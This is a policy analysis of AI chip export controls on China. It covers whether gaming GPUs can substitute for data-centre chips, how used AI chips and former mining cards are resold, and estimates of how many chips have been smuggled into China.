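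*Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, also argues that China's total number of chips matters less than whether it can concentrate enough of them for one laboratory. According to CSIS, a mix of modified, smuggled and domestic chips could already match a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, and perhaps one several times larger. That mix would no longer be enough once a single frontier model needs millions of GPUs, which CSIS expects by 2030 if current trends continue.

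DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted by IFP, said that the company had never been short of money and that its difficulty was the bans on advanced chips. The chip shortage may appear first in inference, where millions of users compete for the same chips. The Asia Society piece reports that Zhipu had to cut new daily subscriptions to its coding service to 20 per cent of their earlier number because demand had overwhelmed its servers.

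Relying on weak or scattered chips handicaps a government's rivals, and the handicap grows with the size of frontier runs. This helps the government keep its lead, but it does much less to stop rivals from reaching a fixed level of capability. A developer with 29,000 A100s instead of 29,000 H100s has a little under a third of the computing power. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, it can train an equally capable model about a year later.

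## Can gaming graphics cards replace controlled chips?

Ordinary computer shops sell some of the weaker chips that a developer could fall back on. Chinese technology companies have bought Nvidia's gaming cards in bulk for AI. The cards are a good substitute for controlled chips for running fairly small models, but a poor one for training large models.

### What a gaming card lacks

Nvidia's gaming and data-centre chips have the same kind of circuits for AI arithmetic and use the same programming software, CUDA. Some also share a design. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2022, and the L40S, a data-centre card, both use versions of the AD102 chip. The H100 has its own design. The table compares the H100 with Nvidia's last two top gaming cards.

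| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 24 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.35 |
| Link to other chips (gigabytes a second) | 64 | 128 | 900 |
| 16-bit training speed (trillion operations a second) | 165 | 210 | 990 |
| TPP | 5,300 | 6,700 | 15,800 |
| Maximum power | 450 W | 575 W | 700 W |
| Price at launch | $1,599 | $1,999 | about $34,000 |

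Gaming cards use ordinary graphics memory instead of the expensive high-bandwidth kind. They also lack Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip links, so they have to exchange data through the computer's motherboard, which is much slower. As a rule, training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need the memory of 336 RTX 5090s or 134 H100s.

Nvidia also limits the cards' arithmetic speed. A chip multiplies pairs of 16-bit numbers and adds the products to a running total, which developers usually keep in 32-bit form during training to avoid rounding errors. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training a small language model, notes that an artificial limit halves the RTX 5090's speed in this mode. TPP does not reflect the limit because it is based on a chip's highest speed in any format. An RTX 5090 therefore has 42 per cent of an H100's TPP but only 21 per cent of its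 usual training speed.

The remaining differences are practical. Most gaming cards are bulky and blow hot air around inside the case, whereas a server needs slim cards that push air straight out of the back. Nvidia's driver licence forbids using gaming cards in data centres, and anyone who ignores it can expect little support or warranty cover. But the licence is a contract with Nvidia rather than an export rule, and Nvidia would probably struggle to enforce it against a data centre in China.

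### Training works well until the model outgrows the card

A gaming card can be excellent value for a small model. *Puro-2B* describes a cluster of RTX 5090s that reached about 73 per cent of its rated speed, after allowing for the mix of number formats. In *Asuka-FM* (2026), a single RTX 4090 trained an image generator in 149 hours for about $49, while comparable models cost $2,000 to $5,000 to train on servers with several GPUs. The RTX 4090 was also nearly twice as fast at this job as an A40, an older data-centre card whose 48 gigabytes of memory didn't help because the job needed only about 15.

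Ordinary training of a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, needs about 112 gigabytes of memory, nearly five times what an RTX 4090 holds. In *Exploiting Block Coordinate Descent for Cost-Effective LLM Model Training*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) updated one block of the model at a time, so each card had to store much less. On RTX 4090s, this cut the cost to 2.6 per cent of that of ordinary training on the same cards, with no loss of accuracy. On A100s and A800s, which have more memory, it cut the cost only to about a third, so much of the saving on the gaming cards probably came from easing their memory shortage.

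Those models are about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-V3 or smaller. A run of 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation would take about 138,000 RTX 5090s drawing 79 MW, or 29,000 H100s drawing 20 MW. The run would probably need even more RTX 5090s than that, because their slow links would make 40 per cent utilisation very hard to reach.

### Running a finished model is much easier

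Memory bandwidth matters most here, and an RTX 5090 has a little over half of an H100's. Generating each token requires reading 20 gigabytes of weights, so for a single user the RTX 5090 can generate at most about 90 tokens a second and the H100 about 170. The RTX 5090's rate is still far faster than anyone reads.

Gaming cards' advantage disappears when the model has to be spread over several of them. In one test in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), with 64 requests at a time, two RTX 5090s got through 11 per cent less work than one. The likely reason is that the links between the cards are slow.

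Chinese workshops get around the memory limit by soldering a card's processor onto a new board that has room for extra memory chips. Versions of the RTX 3090 and RTX 4090 with 48 gigabytes are on sale, as is an RTX 5080 with 32. Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* found a Shenzhen company offering an RTX 5090 with three times the normal memory for $3,888, 35 per cent less than an unmodified card cost in the United States.

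That last offer looks doubtful. Gerke, in *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht*, questioned both the price and the specifications. A 96-gigabyte card did turn up in November, inside a complete PC, but HardverFokusz.hu's *96 GB memóriás RTX 5090 tűnt fel Kínában* (2026) reported that it was apparently built on the RTX Pro 6000. That professional card ships with 96 gigabytes and sells for at least €16,500. The 48-gigabyte cards are better established, and each can hold a model with about 70 billion parameters at 4 bits per weight.

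### How far behind is a single card?

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that run on one top gaming card match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It first worked out how large a model fits:

*memory needed = weights + cache + overhead*

When compressed to about 4 bits each, a model's weights take 0.54 bytes per parameter. The model's working record of the conversation, called the cache, takes about 7 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens, and the software takes about 2 gigabytes more. That leaves room for a model with 27 billion parameters on an RTX 4090 and 40 billion on an RTX 5090.

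Epoch AI then compared the trend in these models' scores with the trend for frontier models. The average lag was 6.3 months on a combined index of several tests, a little over 7 on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 per cent on a set of very hard science questions in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75.

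The true lag is probably somewhat longer. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular tests. Reasoning models can also average 20,000 tokens per answer, which requires a larger cache. By Epoch AI's figures, this would reduce the largest model an RTX 5090 can run from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. However, the small models were catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

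Models that fit on one RTX 5090 include OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, all from 2025. Google's Gemma 4 E4B, released in 2026, is small enough for a phone. The investor Tunguz says it matches GPT-4o, which came out 23 months earlier, but the comparison seems to rest on one fairly easy programming test.

The most capable open models are much closer to the frontier. Since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, but the largest are far too big for one card. DeepSeek-V3 would need at least 12 RTX 5090s at 4 bits per weight. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), the company founder Ahmad Osman predicted that a future model as capable as GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open model, would run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, about 18 months after the talk. He called this conservative, but it is longer than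 Epoch AI's figures would suggest, and GLM-5.2 was already behind the frontier.

### How US rules treat gaming cards

The US government regulates gaming cards more lightly than equally fast data-centre chips. When BIS rewrote its chip rules in October 2023, it wanted to cover slower data-centre chips that a company could use in large numbers. CSET thinks officials wanted to lower the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600, but that would also have covered gaming cards. BIS therefore made the rules depend on whether a chip was "designed or marketed" for data centres.

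A data-centre chip needs a full licence for China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. A gaming card never needs a full licence under these rules. It is uncontrolled below a TPP of 4,800, and above that it qualifies for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter has to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping such a card to China, and BIS decides whether the sale can go ahead.

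The RTX 4090 and the L40S therefore get different treatment, although they share a design and both exceed 4,800. The rule is also much looser outside China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. In CSET's examples, an exporter could send RTX 4090s to a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam or a ByteDance subsidiary in Britain without a licence, but would need one to send H100s.

Nvidia stopped selling the RTX 4090 in China and designed the RTX 4090D, which has 11 per cent fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had said that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But the RTX 4090D stayed legal. PC Gamer first reported in *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* (2024) that new US limits would stop it, then corrected the story because those limits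 apply to whole computer systems.

Nvidia did the same with the next generation, keeping the RTX 5090D just under the TPP limit of 4,800, but this time the US government intervened. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D under a 'full sales ban' in China* reported that the 2025 restrictions on the H20 had also ended sales of the RTX 5090D. Nvidia replaced it that August with the RTX 5090D V2, which, according to the industry analyst Peddie, has 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and a narrower connection to it. Since the RTX 5090D already met the TPP limit, the new restrictions seem to have been about memory.

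The next obstacle came from China, where customs stopped granting import permits for the V2 on 15 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*, which cited the Financial Times. Beijing was also telling its largest AI companies to stop buying Nvidia processors. But it published no formal notice, and in June *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported that a Chinese card maker denied there had been any ban. Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures lists the restriction as in force with no end date (*Government reportedly restricts the import of Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 gaming chips*, 2026).

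The US rule changes of 2026 covered data-centre chips and remote access to them, and apparently left the 2023 treatment of gaming cards in place. The combination of rules is now rather odd, because BIS will consider licences for the H200, which does training arithmetic nearly five times as fast as an RTX 5090. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) described the policy as still in flux and doubted whether China would accept the chips. In May, President Trump said that China was blocking purchases of H200s that the US had already approved.

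### What a 2024 study expected

Erich Grunewald's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* (IAPS, 2024) is the most thorough study of the question. It simulates three scenarios in which Chinese buyers try to collect as many high-end gaming cards as they can until 2035.

- In the baseline, the buyers import cards legally and try not to provoke stricter controls. Grunewald considered this likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly worked and US policy on gaming cards stayed much the same.
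- With massive investment, they spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. Grunewald thought this implausible because BIS would react, and treated it as an upper bound.
- With improved enforcement, they can buy fewer cards legally and have to smuggle others.

A well-funded effort could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years, though better policy and enforcement could cut that to about a third. Each card would cost less than a tenth as much as a data-centre chip and offer three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. But data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035.

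Grunewald estimated that this would be enough to repeat GPT-4's training quickly and, within five years, to match the compute he expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5, but not to keep up with the frontier. The cards would provide at most about a fifth of the compute he forecast from China's own AI chips. He therefore expected demand for gaming cards to depend mainly on how many good chips China could make itself, and also on smuggling and foreign cloud services.

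### A million cards in a year

Chinese companies have bought cards much faster than a ten-year estimate of "hundreds of thousands or even millions" suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*, relaying a Financial Times report of October 2026, put their purchases at more than 1 million gaming and workstation cards. Domestic production of AI chips had doubled that year but still fell short of what the biggest technology companies wanted. So Grunewald was right that the shortage of Chinese chips would drive demand, even though domestic output was growing fast. (The total includes workstation cards, and the number of gaming cards alone is unknown.)

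A million RTX 5090s would have the rated training speed of about 210,000 H100s, and a million RTX 5090D V2s that of about 150,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a million cards would add 8 to 10 per cent. How they compare with domestic output depends on which estimate of Huawei's 2025 production is right. If Huawei doubled its output in 2026, a million cards would equal 12 to 20 per cent of that year's output using the research firms' estimates, which fits the study's "fifth or less", but half or more using the US government's.

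Other evidence of bulk use is plentiful but weaker. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), by the hardware review channel Gamers Nexus, includes interviews in China with middlemen, users, and repairers who salvage chips from dead boards. In October 2026, leaked footage appeared to show workers in a Chinese factory taking new RTX 5090s apart. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026), which summarises another Tom's Hardware report, says that the workers move the chips and memory to slim server cards, and that factories may convert thousands a day. That is consistent with a million a year, or about 2,700 a day, but the daily figure rests on the leaked video.

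The price forecast has proved wrong. The RTX 5090 cost $1,999 at its launch in January 2025. By September 2026, the cheapest US listings had passed $5,000, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). A month later, Fox and Lion gave a starting price of $8,500 for cards from Nvidia's partners and reported that Nvidia had halted production. At its launch price, an RTX 5090 offered about 3.6 times as much training speed per dollar as an H100 at its 2022 price of $34,000. At $5,000 it offered 1.4 times as much, and at $8,500 it offered slightly less than the H100. Chinese companies still buying at such prices probably can't get enough data-centre chips.

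The speed gap also looks wider than the study's forecast. An H100 is rated 4.7 times as fast as an RTX 5090 in ordinary 16-bit training, and Nvidia's newer B200 is rated nearly 11 times as fast. Real training speeds depend on more than these ratings, but the slow links between gaming cards slow down real training too.

### Who would pay for stricter control?

BIS could lower the TPP threshold for gaming cards, but it would then affect many more ordinary buyers for each unit of computing power it denied. To deny the training speed of one H100, it has to stop the sale of about five RTX 5090s, nine RTX 5080s (the next card down) or 16 RTX 5070s. A threshold of 1,600, the lower one for data-centre chips, would cover all three models. Companies sell tens of millions of PC graphics cards worldwide each year, mostly to people who want to play games.

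Asia Times described Beijing's own restriction as a setback for Chinese gamers and hobbyist AI developers, which suggests who a control would affect. Outside China, AI companies are already outbidding gamers for the same cards. A control that kept RTX 5090s out of Chinese servers might therefore lower card prices in the United States, although a general memory shortage has also pushed prices up.

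Grunewald preferred to concentrate on large buyers. He advised BIS to keep the "designed or marketed" test for now, because nobody had proposed a technical definition that chip designers couldn't get around. He recommended refusing the licence exception to companies on US blacklists and to any future gaming card that is very good at large AI jobs. Exporters would have to check their customers properly to use the exception. Nvidia could void the warranty on cards used in data centres and make its gaming chips more distinct from its other chips.

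These measures would barely affect ordinary owners, and they suit a government that wants to preserve a lead. Checks on customers can catch a distributor who orders cards by the pallet, though probably not hundreds of people who each buy a few in shops. But a million RTX 5090s are only about 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If BIS approved 210,000 H200s and China let them in, they would add the same training speed, with far better memory and links between chips.

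A government that wants to keep a fixed capability out of reach has to consider more than large buyers. If someone releases a dangerous model that fits in 32 gigabytes of memory, anyone who already owns an RTX 5090 can run it at home.

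## Where do used data-centre chips and former mining cards go?

Companies replace data-centre chips long before most of them stop working, and the old ones can end up with owners no manufacturer or regulator has checked. Nobody publishes a reliable count of second-hand AI chips. The best evidence is on prices, which in 2026 gave most owners good reason to keep their chips.

### Why an owner sells a working chip

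Once an owner has paid for a chip, running it makes money as long as the rent covers the running costs:

*hourly profit = rent × share of hours rented − (electricity + hosting)*

Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, puts the cost of running an A100 at about $0.05 an hour for electricity and $0.36 for hosting, which covers data-centre space, cooling and a network connection. Zeoli puts its rent at $1.02 to $1.58 an hour. Even at the lowest rent, the owner breaks even if customers use the chip 40 per cent of the time. At $1.25 an hour and 70 per cent use, the owner earns about $4,100 a year after these costs.

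By that test, hardly anyone should give up an A100. The reason to sell one is to free its electricity and space for a newer chip. A data centre with 1 megawatt for its chips can run 2,500 A100s or 1,000 B200s, and the B200s do nearly three times as much work in total. At the mid-2026 rents that Cruz reported, the A100s would bring in $3,125 an hour when fully rented and the B200s $6,250, a difference of about $27 million a year. Epoch AI cites an estimate of $44,000 to $49,000 per chip for complete Blackwell servers, so the new hardware would cost around $46 million and pay for itself in under two years, or sooner if the A100s sold well.

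An owner with spare electricity, or with a building that can't cool B200 servers, can instead put the B200s somewhere else and leave the A100s running.

### What old chips earn and what they sell for

The rent for an H100 fell for two years and then rose. According to Zeoli, it was more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 and $3.60 in early 2025. One-year contracts, which are usually cheaper, reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025. By March 2026 they cost $2.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which attributes the rise to demand from AI agents and image and video generators. Expensive memory had also raised the price of new servers, so some operators delayed buying them. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median advertised price of $3.53, well above what customers were paying.

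Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020. In November 2026 the average on Akash Network, a rental marketplace, was $1.49.

Resale prices are much harder to establish. Hashrate Index calls them the "most requested and least available information" in the used market. In April 2026, *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (Standard Mobile Company, 2026) gave a price of $2,800 to $4,500 for a used A100. Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, found refurbished A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory at about $7,800, but warns that such asking prices don't establish a market-wide price. The marketplace Stoa shows $9,490 for the 80-gigabyte version on its website, *The market behind AI hardware*, though that may be only an illustration. A new A100 cost $10,000 to $15,000 in 2022 and 2023, so these figures range from about a fifth of the original price to nearly all of it.

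One offer was large enough to matter for AI policy. In October 2026, a dealer listed 9,600 A100s on eBay for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. The price works out at about $6,200 per chip, including the servers' other processors, or roughly 18 months of the profit in the example above. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips could together complete a training run of 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in 97 days.

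### Do company accounts assume that chips last too long?

A company that buys a server spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, which accountants call depreciation over a useful life. A longer useful life means a smaller expense each year and a higher reported profit. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, describes how the large cloud companies moved from three or four years to five or six. In early 2025, Amazon cut the life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised most of its own to five and a half. (Microsoft's extension from 15 to 25 years in July 2026, which Fortune (2026) reported, was for data-centre buildings.)

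The investor Michael Burry estimates that these assumptions will understate the industry's depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, by the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, makes a fuller case. Kshirsagar disputes Nvidia's argument that old chips find buyers for less demanding work. He argues that those buyers are too few, that a much better generation arrives every 12 to 18 months, and that data centres short of power will replace old chips first. Late in 2025, H100s rented for $2.10 an hour and A100s for $1.35, prices he took to be little more than the cost of running them.

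That last point conflicts with Zeoli's figure of $0.40 an hour, and rents have since risen. But Kshirsagar's main prediction is about what happens once Blackwell chips are plentiful, which they aren't yet. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) found that companies had installed just under 5 per cent of the tracked systems that combine Blackwell chips with Nvidia's own processors.

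Cooper doesn't find the companies' estimates of useful life unreasonable. Useful life is how long a particular company plans to use its equipment, so two companies can in good faith give different answers for the same chip. A company that gets it wrong eventually has to admit it, as Amazon did when it recorded about $920 million in charges, mostly for equipment it was retiring early. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, adds that a chip that still works can have been a bad investment.

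Forecasts of when chips will reach the used market should give more weight to when owners actually retire them. According to Zeoli, Google's cloud business shut down its last P100s nine years after the chip's launch, Microsoft retired the V100 after eight years, and both had dropped the K80 after about seven. The chips all still worked, and their owners had kept them for longer than is assumed in even the most generous accounts.

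### Has scarcity kept old chips where they are?

Rented data-centre chips have mostly stayed in use. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, some of them until 2028. Most of the rental companies it asked had no H100s or H200s becoming available. CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. CoreWeave had earlier re-rented a batch of H100s at 95 per cent of the original price.

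Loan terms also limit the resale of chips. Cape Fear Advisors' *The Second Contract* (2026) reports that credit agreements at three cloud companies, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, forbid them to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Such loans usually run for three to five years, so the restriction ends at about the time an owner might want to sell the servers.

Standard Mobile Company tells the opposite story, of cloud companies discarding two-year-old chips and a used market worth $4.2 billion. It sells used hardware, and its total is hard to believe. At its own prices, $4.2 billion would buy over a million A100s. Nvidia's revenue suggests that it sold somewhere between 600,000 and 1 million of them in its fiscal year to January 2023, when the A100 was still its main AI chip. Much of the $4.2 billion would therefore have to be H100s and other expensive chips, and SemiAnalysis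 found almost nobody giving up H100s. (CoreWeave gains from the idea that old chips stay valuable, and SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals itself, but signed contracts are better evidence than a reseller's estimate.)

There also aren't many old chips to sell yet. About seven-eighths of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was less than two years old. If owners keep those chips for five to eight years, most of them will come up for sale between 2029 and 2033.

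### Brokers, lenders and recyclers

Chips that do leave their first owner can take several routes, and each leaves different records.

| Seller | How it gets the chips | Records it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Broker or online marketplace | Buys from owners, or matches them with buyers | Private invoices and shipping papers; a public listing shows the asking price but not the buyer |
| Leasing company | Owns the chips throughout and takes them back when the lease ends | A private inventory, usually with serial numbers |
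| Bankrupt cloud company | Sells its equipment under a court's supervision | Public court filings, which may describe thousands of chips in one line |
| Lender | Seizes chips that secured an unpaid loan | In the US, a public notice naming the borrower and the type of collateral; details stay in the loan file |
| Recycler | Collects old equipment, wipes or shreds the disks and resells what works | Private certificates for the former owner, often listing serial numbers |

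Recyclers are an established route for used chips from the largest cloud companies to smaller ones. Hashrate Index reports that refurbished H100s, which the seller has tested and may guarantee, sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than H100s sold as used. Online marketplaces are a newer route, and Compute Exchange, which already arranged rentals, opened one for used H100s and A100s in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

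Only the court filings and loan notices are public, and neither is designed to track chips to their next owners. Air Street Press, which tracks large clusters from public sources, found only 41,208 A100s, or 4 to 7 per cent of what Nvidia probably sold in that one fiscal year. The rest may well be in their first owners' smaller clusters, but no public record shows how many are.

### What happened to the mining cards

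So far, cryptocurrency miners have put far more hardware on the used market than AI companies have. Miners earn new coins by competing to solve a computing puzzle. The puzzle used by Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, depended on reading memory quickly, which suited graphics cards. Jon Peddie Research, an analyst firm, estimated that miners bought more than 3 million cards during the 2017 boom. Cryptocurrency prices crashed the next year, and miners sold many of the cards. A bigger boom began in late 2020. To protect its supply to gamers, Nvidia halved the Ethereum mining speed of some new cards, but miners had found a way around the limit by May 2022.

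Ethereum ended mining on 15 September 2022, when it switched to a system in which participants put down a deposit instead of doing computation. Its miners had been making about 900 trillion guesses a second. An RTX 3070, a popular gaming card, makes about 60 million, so the network equalled about 15 million of those cards. The true number could be several million higher or lower, because many cards were slower and some miners used specialised machines. Nobody counted how many cards were sold, kept for gaming or moved to smaller cryptocurrencies.

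Fifteen million RTX 3070s have the rated training speed of about 600,000 H100s, but very little of that was usable for AI. Most mining cards had 6 to 12 gigabytes of memory, and eight gigabytes can hold a model with about 7 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Miners also connected their cards through the narrowest type of slot, which carries about 1 gigabyte a second, because mining involves almost no exchange of data. Training a model on the cards would have required moving them into better computers first. Many were AMD cards, which had poor AI software. The main exception was the RTX 3090, which has 24 gigabytes of memory, as much as an RTX 4090.

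Bitcoin-mining chips are useless for AI. They repeat one calculation, a scrambling function called SHA-256, trillions of times a second until the result falls below a target. The chip's fixed circuits carry out only the steps of that function, which add, shift and compare whole numbers. The chip can't multiply the decimal numbers in a neural network, has almost no memory and can't load a different program.

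Mining companies' sites have proved much more valuable for AI than their chips. A 100-megawatt site could power around 50,000 B200s, with half the electricity going to cooling and the rest of the servers. The owner still has to install better cooling, backup power and faster networks. CoreWeave began in 2017 as an Ethereum miner called Atlantic Crypto. IREN, a Bitcoin miner, has ordered 50,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Core Scientific, another Bitcoin miner, went bankrupt in 2022 and now rents space to CoreWeave. Its bankruptcy shows how quickly a default can transfer a large amount of hardware to a new owner. The company gave one lender more than 27,000 mining machines to cancel a debt of $38.6 million.

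### Why export rules weaken with each resale

US export law covers a chip however old it is and however many owners it has had. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992, just above the threshold of 4,800, so an exporter still needs a licence to send one to China. Anyone who buys, finances or repairs a chip knowing it was exported illegally also breaks the law. But a sale within the United States needs no licence unless the seller knows that the buyer will export the chip illegally, so the owner could sell the eBay cluster there without BIS knowing.

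Nvidia and the big server makers know their customers, employ compliance staff and have a lot to lose, but a dealer three sales later may be a small company abroad that has never dealt with BIS. Suppose each seller has an 80 per cent chance of keeping an accurate record and giving it to investigators. Investigators could then trace a chip through three sales about half the time, and through five sales about a third of the time.

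Exporters may also discard their records while the chips are still in use. US rules generally require them to keep records for five years, so a company that exported an A100 in 2020 could have thrown its paperwork away in 2025. CoreWeave expects to be renting out chips of that generation in 2029. Chinese buyers have a strong reason to look for old chips. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported that five-year-old A100 servers were selling in China for up to $82,000, three times their earlier price.

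### Registering, buying back or destroying old chips

The paperwork for the registry of chip transfers that Sastry and colleagues suggest would cost little, since even $50 per transfer is less than 1 per cent of the price of a $6,200 A100. Enforcement would cost more, because a dealer willing to smuggle chips won't report the sale. Owners would have a stronger reason to register if Nvidia refused repairs and software updates for unregistered chips, although buyers can manage without the manufacturer by using repair shops like those in China. The registry would also record how much computing power each owner has, which is commercially sensitive, so its operator would have to protect the data from theft.

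A government could start with planned disposals. In Vincent (2026), *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*, Linda Li of the recycling company Re-Teck argues that operators should plan a chip's next use before installing it. Her concern is wasted money, but such a plan could also name an approved buyer or recycler.

Buying chips back is affordable on a small scale. At $6,200 each, the 93,000 A100s needed for a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would cost about $580 million, though such a large buyer would push the price up. The harder problem is that sellers could spend the money on newer chips. Seven A100s would bring in about $43,000, which is close to the price of one B200 that is as fast as the seven combined. Unless the government also limited new chips, it would mostly be paying for upgrades. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* covers both old and new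 chips by having countries gather their existing AI chips in monitored facilities and controlling new production.

Requiring chips to be destroyed when their first owner retires them avoids that problem, but it deprives the owner of the resale price and poorer users of a source of cheap hardware. Academic researchers would be affected most. By Air Street Press's count, the A100 still appears in more AI research papers than the H100 and H200 together. Inspectors would also have to check that recyclers shredded the processors and memory as well as the disks, because repairers already salvage working parts from dead boards.

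## How many chips have reached China despite the export controls?

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power at that time and roughly a third of China's. If China had about 1.3 million H100-equivalents from lawful imports and its own factories, smuggled chips made up between 18 and 55 per cent of its total across that range.

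These figures cover only chips that physically entered China, so they leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Counting from both ends of the trade

Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI made one estimate from the chips leaving supply chains and another from the chips reaching buyers. For both, it ran simulations that drew a random value for each uncertain number thousands of times.

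The first estimate starts from 12 cases in 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone to China or gone missing. Together the cases involve about 157,000 chips, equal to 282,000 H100s. That sum may be too high, because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have arrived. It may also be too low, because some smugglers don't get caught. In simplified form, the calculation is

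*smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected*

Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the chips in the largest case reached China, and between none and all of those in the second largest. It also subtracts about a fifth to allow for inaccurate reporting. The middle values of these assumptions imply that about 150,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents reached China. The table shows how much the total depends on the detection rate.

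| Share of smuggling detected | Total if 150,000 H100e of the alleged chips arrived | Total if all 282,000 H100e arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 600,000 | 1.1 million |
| 60% | 250,000 | 470,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 350,000 |

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent (or 10 to 60, according to one of its notes), guided by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It expects investigators to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trades, since catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments.

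There is reason to expect that US authorities catch only a small share of chip smuggling. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, put smugglers' likely profits from just three reported cases at $140 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security's yearly budget for enforcing all export controls was $55 million.

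The second estimate starts from sellers in China. Selling these chips is legal there, so dealers advertise and reporters can find some of them. Epoch AI assumes that there were 38 to 150 sizeable sellers in 2024 and each sold between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Near the middle of those ranges, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would have sold 120,000. Epoch AI also assumes that about 18 per cent of smuggled chips bypass these sellers, which raises the total to just under 150,000.

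Over both years, the first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second gives 700,000. Epoch AI averaged them, giving more weight to the first. The resulting range is narrower than either method's own, which is justified only if the two methods make unrelated errors. The methods share five of the 12 cases, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published range.

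### Two cases make up most of the allegations

Almost 90 per cent of the alleged computing power comes from two cases, one linked to the American server maker Supermicro and the other to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The remaining ten cases total about 28,000 H100-equivalents.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside contractor. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at their direction in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Supermicro isn't a defendant.

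The contractor pleaded guilty in October (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and his trial has moved to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). The plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but no court has yet ruled on the co-founder's part in it or on how many chips reached China.

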